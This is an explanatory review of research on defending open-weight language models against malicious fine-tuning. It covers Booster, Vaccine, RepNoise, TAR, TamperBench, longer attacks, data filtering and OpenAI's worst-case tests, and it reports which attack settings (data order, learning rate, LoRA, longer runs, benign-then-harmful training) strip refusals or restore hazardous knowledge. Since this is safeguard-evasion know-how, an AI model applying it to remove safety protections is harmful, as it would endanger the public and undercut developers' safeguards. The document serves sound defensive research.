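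On mathematics with p = 0.2, Antibody lowered a Llama 2 model's harmfulness score from 23.9 to 1.2, compared with 9.1 for Booster and 5.9 for Lisa. Its accuracy was 15.1%, compared with 16.3% for Booster and 9.2% for Lisa. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of passes from 10 to 100, Booster's harmfulness score rose steeply while Antibody's stayed below 10. Antibody's score began to rise significantly only at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the usual one. Antibody did worse than Lisa on open-ended instructions, with a harmfulness score of 24.2 against 11.4.

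Most of this improvement depends on the service controlling the customer's fine-tuning run. The flat region alone gave a score of 13.0, which is worse than Booster. Adding the example weights brought it to 4.4, and adding the practice at refusing brought it to 1.2. Somebody who downloads the model would train without the example weights. Even within a service, the weighting only helps if the dataset contains benign examples to favor. The weights in a batch always add up to one, so a dataset of only harmful examples (p = 1) would still push the model towards harmful answers. The tests only went up to p = 0.25.

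In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues raised a different objection in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, that researchers had evaluated Vaccine and Booster separately and left open whether they reinforce each other. The Booster paper had already tried combining them, which lowered the average score from 45.1 to 41.2 when safety examples were scarce. Unlike that earlier test, the newer work counts explicit refusals separately from harmful content.

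Its hybrid, VaccineBooster, computes the refusal gradient with Vaccine's shifted embeddings and adds Booster's correction in the same step, which takes about four passes. The researchers attacked each model with 500 harmful examples. Afterward, the hybrid had the lowest harmful-content score from OpenAI's moderation tool (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine). But it refused only 20% of requests, while Booster refused 50% and Vaccine 30%. Akram and colleagues suggest that shifting the embeddings mainly affects what a model writes, and that Booster's penalty mainly preserves its tendency to refuse.

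The evidence for this division is thin, as they acknowledge. They used ten test prompts and one run per setting, with no undefended model for comparison. When they repeated the hybrid's run, it refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. They also gave Booster's penalty a default weight of 0.001, compared with 5 in the original experiments, so the comparison may be weak evidence about Booster as its designers used it. The attack's overall effect is clearer. All three models refused every prompt before it, and none refused more than half of them afterwards.

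### RepNoise and TAR: defenses for published weights

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has the model's weights and the developer can no longer intervene. To be viable, a defense must ensure that pushing the model past a chosen level of harmfulness takes more training steps than the attacker can run. The protected model must also keep its ordinary abilities, remain trainable on harmless tasks, and resist training on harmful examples that the developer did not use to build the defense.

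Their method, RepNoise, rests on the idea that ordinary safety training routes around harmful knowledge and leaves it in place. It minimizes a loss with three parts:

loss on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful representations from random noise) − β × (loss on harmful text)

The first part preserves general ability. The last has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less probable. Alone, however, the last part changes mostly the final layers, and an attacker can quickly reuse the representations of harmful text that remain in the earlier ones. The middle part pushes those representations towards random noise at every layer, which leaves less to recover. Changing the earlier layers proved essential, since the protection disappeared when the researchers froze the first ten layers during the defensive training, whereas freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

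Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness with a classifier that scores from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the original model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score ended between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered general benchmark scores by at most two percentage points, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as before. Unlike the Vaccine and Booster experiments, these covered p = 1. Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise also mitigated Qi's benign attack and the attack with no openly harmful content.

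Rosati and colleagues described RepNoise as the first defense of its kind against "in-distribution" attacks, which use harmful examples from the same dataset as the defensive training. This limitation matters because a developer cannot expect an attacker to use that dataset. RepNoise still worked when the researchers left categories of harm, such as violent crime, out of the defensive training, but the omitted questions also came from BeaverTails. An attack could break the defense by using harmful questions from Qi and colleagues' dataset, a higher learning rate, or more data.

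Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, prepare the model for a longer attack. Their method, TAR, mainly protects against the recovery of specific hazardous knowledge, in biology, chemistry and computer security, and they also applied it to refusals. A first round of training scrambles the model's representations of the hazardous subject. Then the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard has survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it survives better:

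min over θ of λ₁ · average over attacks of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_safe is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_keep is low when the model keeps its general abilities. Booster penalizes the progress an attacker makes in one step, whereas TAR evaluates the model after the attack.

Whether this worked depended on the choice of L_safe. When the developer tried to maximize the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model so that, after an attack, its next-word predictions on hazardous text would be as uncertain as possible. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run.

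The test used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous expertise, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge. The last column gives the loss of general knowledge, measured before any attack.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, attacked | TAR, attacked | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
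|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

A loss of 7 to 13 points in general knowledge is a serious drawback for a developer who wants people to use the model. The benefit was also much smaller for refusals, the safeguard that Qi and colleagues had attacked. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from TAR's model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, TAR's model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversational ability, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

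TAR's threat model is an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computation, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. Within that limit, protection was weaker against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. An early version failed against an attacker who trained the model on harmless text and then on hazardous biology, which recovered 58.7% accuracy. After the researchers added this sequence to the simulations, accuracy fell to 29.7%. Developers can apparently fix a known weakness this way if someone finds it before release.

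The revised paper claims that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". After outside researchers questioned the first results, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a bug had made their test attacks reuse data orders from the model's training. With the bug fixed, the biology safeguard held consistently for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome depended on how the attacker shuffled the data.

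## Whether the defenses hold under harder tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the developers' own tests of TAR and RepNoise with small changes. They found that the results for both defenses depended partly on the order of the attacker's training examples. Qi's co-authors included Nicholas Carlini of Google, who had broken many published defenses in other areas of machine learning.

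Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if it is impossible, or much harder, to remove by changing the model's weights. A safeguard provides average-case safety if ordinary users are unlikely to remove it by accident. It provides worst-case security only if no adversary can remove it, however many times they try. RepNoise and TAR both aim for worst-case security, so one successful attack counts against them even if most attacks fail. A developer can still make a narrower claim, which they compare to the rating of a household safe that may certify only that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

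### Small changes to the original tests

The original code for testing RepNoise presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the released model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they obtained. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the same attack on the unprotected Llama 2 model. When they replaced the original code with a widely used training library, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

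They then repeated three attacks from the TAR paper on a model that TAR had trained to lack hazardous biology knowledge. Before any attack, its accuracy was no better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeat tests, the best of five runs for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

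The original paper had made TAR look stronger by reporting an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that these largely broke the safeguard. The average measures how well TAR holds up across all 28 attacks, but an attacker can choose the two that work.

Qi and colleagues also doubted that RepNoise or TAR removes harmful information. If a model had lost some knowledge, they argue, training it on unrelated data could not bring that knowledge back. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. This conflicts with Rosati and colleagues' report that RepNoise mitigated attacks of this kind. TAR's model recovered much of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on text from the set TAR was supposed to leave alone.

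Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that TAR reduced the model's general knowledge. It also had other side effects that did not show up in the original tests. The table gives scores for the biology version of the model before any attack.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers to the 2023 paper's requests | 4.3% | 18.8% |

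The model often produced nonsense, even in reply to questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests outside biology, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of its refusals.

Qi and colleagues advise developers to state exactly which changes to a model their safeguard can withstand, and to test it with attacks designed to break it. The TAR paper they examined claimed resistance for up to 5,000 training steps, but the revised version claims only hundreds, which is closer to what they recommend. They do not rule out durable safeguards. Better versions of these methods may last longer, they write, and even the current ones may make attacks harder in some cases.

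### TamperBench

Repeating the tests of two defenses cannot show how others would fare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test for open-weight models and applied nine attacks to 21 of them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of different defenses. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly they complied.

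For each pair of model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, excluding any in which the model's general-knowledge score fell by more than 10% of its value before the attack. Without this limit, the search could select broken models. One attack that scored as highly harmful had cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%, leaving a model of little use to an attacker.

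Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. The unprotected models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but the protected model's general-knowledge score was only about 0.18 before the attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Failure to follow the required answer format explains 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers explain the rest.

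In Qi's terms, one defense, CRL, improved average-case safety but did little for worst-case security. CRL trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. Two of the nine attacks used harmless data, and CRL lowered the average score after these from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, its average was 0.85, the same as with no defense.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses with the original papers' default settings and applied each to three models. With Booster and three others, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defenses, including a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, reduced the Llama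 models' general-knowledge scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1. Average harmfulness still stayed at 0.70 or higher.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a more recent method and found that some safeguards also fail without any retraining.

### Training for longer

TamperBench searches for the settings that work best for an attacker. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same attack for longer. They reviewed fifteen defenses and concluded that each assumes a limited attacker. Vaccine prepares a model for disturbances up to a certain size, Booster for a single step of harmful training, and TAR for a short run. An attacker can exceed these limits once the weights are public.

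They tested six defenses on four models, at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference. The six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

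The rises counted in the 72 out of 72 vary widely in size, with one of 0.022 and another of 0.520. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Capability is average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B-β | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
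| VAA, Qwen3-8B | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B-β | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change, concentrating on the safety examples that the model currently handles worst. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But the protected model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version.

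Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much chance affected their results, which had mattered so much in the tests of RepNoise and TAR. They used one attack dataset and tested no defense that works like RepNoise. They also point out that three passes is a limit, and VAA might fail on Zephyr in a longer attack.

Developers can respond by training against longer attacks, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Simulating a long attack before every training step would take too much computation, so the paper's method, PATCHER, simulates one long attack, records the change in the weights, and reuses it while training the model to stay safe. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 56.0% to 18.2%. When the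 attacker used a different dataset, the share on the same benchmark fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender cannot win by training for longer, because the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the finished model.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who controls the training. Booster was designed for a fine-tuning service, but in the tests by Hossain and Zloczower, the attacker controls the whole run, and the malicious fine-tuning attacks use only harmful data. A defense's failure in these tests is strong evidence against relying on it to protect published weights, but weaker evidence about how it would perform in a service. Neither group tested defenses applied during fine-tuning, such as Lisa.

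Hossain and colleagues partly addressed this difference with a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They first tuned each defense against this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that worked best against the tuned defense. Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, models with the same tuned defenses had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. Booster can therefore work well in roughly the conditions it was designed for, but a provider would have to test whether it does so on its own model.

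The two sides also differ on how long a realistic attacker would train. A safeguard that lasts for 500 steps, as TAR's developers intended, makes an attack more expensive. But Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier advice from Carlini and others that most realistic attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. This is a serious objection for refusals, since harmful examples are easy to find and an attacker mainly needs more computer time to continue. For specialized knowledge, the attacker also needs good training data. Zloczower's longer runs reused the same 9,000 examples, so they do not measure how hard such data is to get.

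Lost capability is harder to judge because some defenses, such as CTRAP, try to make harmful training ruin the model, so that the attacker gets one that complies with harmful requests but can't give useful help. Zloczower and colleagues count this as a success, and TamperBench's limit on lost capability reflects the same view. By that standard, VAA partly worked on Qwen3-8B even though harmfulness rose, because the attacked model lost much of its ability. CTRAP failed by the same standard on Zephyr, where capability fell by only 0.073. But TAR's model loses capability before release, which affects all its users, including the great majority who would never have attacked it.

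### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If the trouble with RepNoise and TAR is that harmful knowledge stays in the model, a developer could instead avoid teaching it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents for removal. In one version, a second model then checked flagged documents from the last stage of training to avoid discarding harmless ones. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

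They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text related to the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Qi and colleagues had proposed fine-tuning on unrelated text to test whether a model had truly lost information. This did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the other protections.

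O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The dataset and questions they used to measure hazardous knowledge cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise.

Filtering can remove specialized facts, but it does not solve the problem Qi identified in 2023, that models stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reliably prevent a model from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone includes in the prompt, and none of the defenses the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied this way. The researchers used small models without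 chat training and measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions.

Later work has generally treated filtering as the strongest existing defense. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can also use the excluded data to make a model harder to retrain on the same subject.

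Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation for these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise. The group proves that the amount of harmful information in a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will relearn slowly. Two sets of weights can produce identical answers and still learn at different speeds. The researchers rewrote the weights of the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* without changing its answers. In a short attack, the rewritten model learned a set of biology questions almost as well as the unfiltered model.

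On questions outside the training set, the filtered model's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.0% with the rewritten weights, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The attack lasted only a few hundred steps, with three runs per setting, so the experiment did not test how the rewritten model would hold up over 10,000 steps. The results support the conclusion that an attacker may be able to remove some of the resistance with little effort. They do not establish the stronger claim by Rosati and colleagues that the original resistance was an artifact of how the weights were written.

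### Measuring the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and ask how dangerous the model would then be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss models. They retrained the larger model until it refused almost no harmful requests, with little effect on its general ability, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

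They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. The retrained model scored slightly higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two performed about equally on average. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The retrained model was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

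This approach depends on the company's own attack being strong enough, not on a safeguard lasting. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better attack might achieve more. OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in pre-training, and saw no clear effect when it compared gpt-oss with a similar model. That does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the researchers there tried to remove the relevant documents altogether.

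In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which released two open-weight models in 2026, combines safety testing before release with research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. It also proposes releasing models in stages. Wallace and colleagues point out that if developers test each new model only against those already available, a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. They recommend that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.
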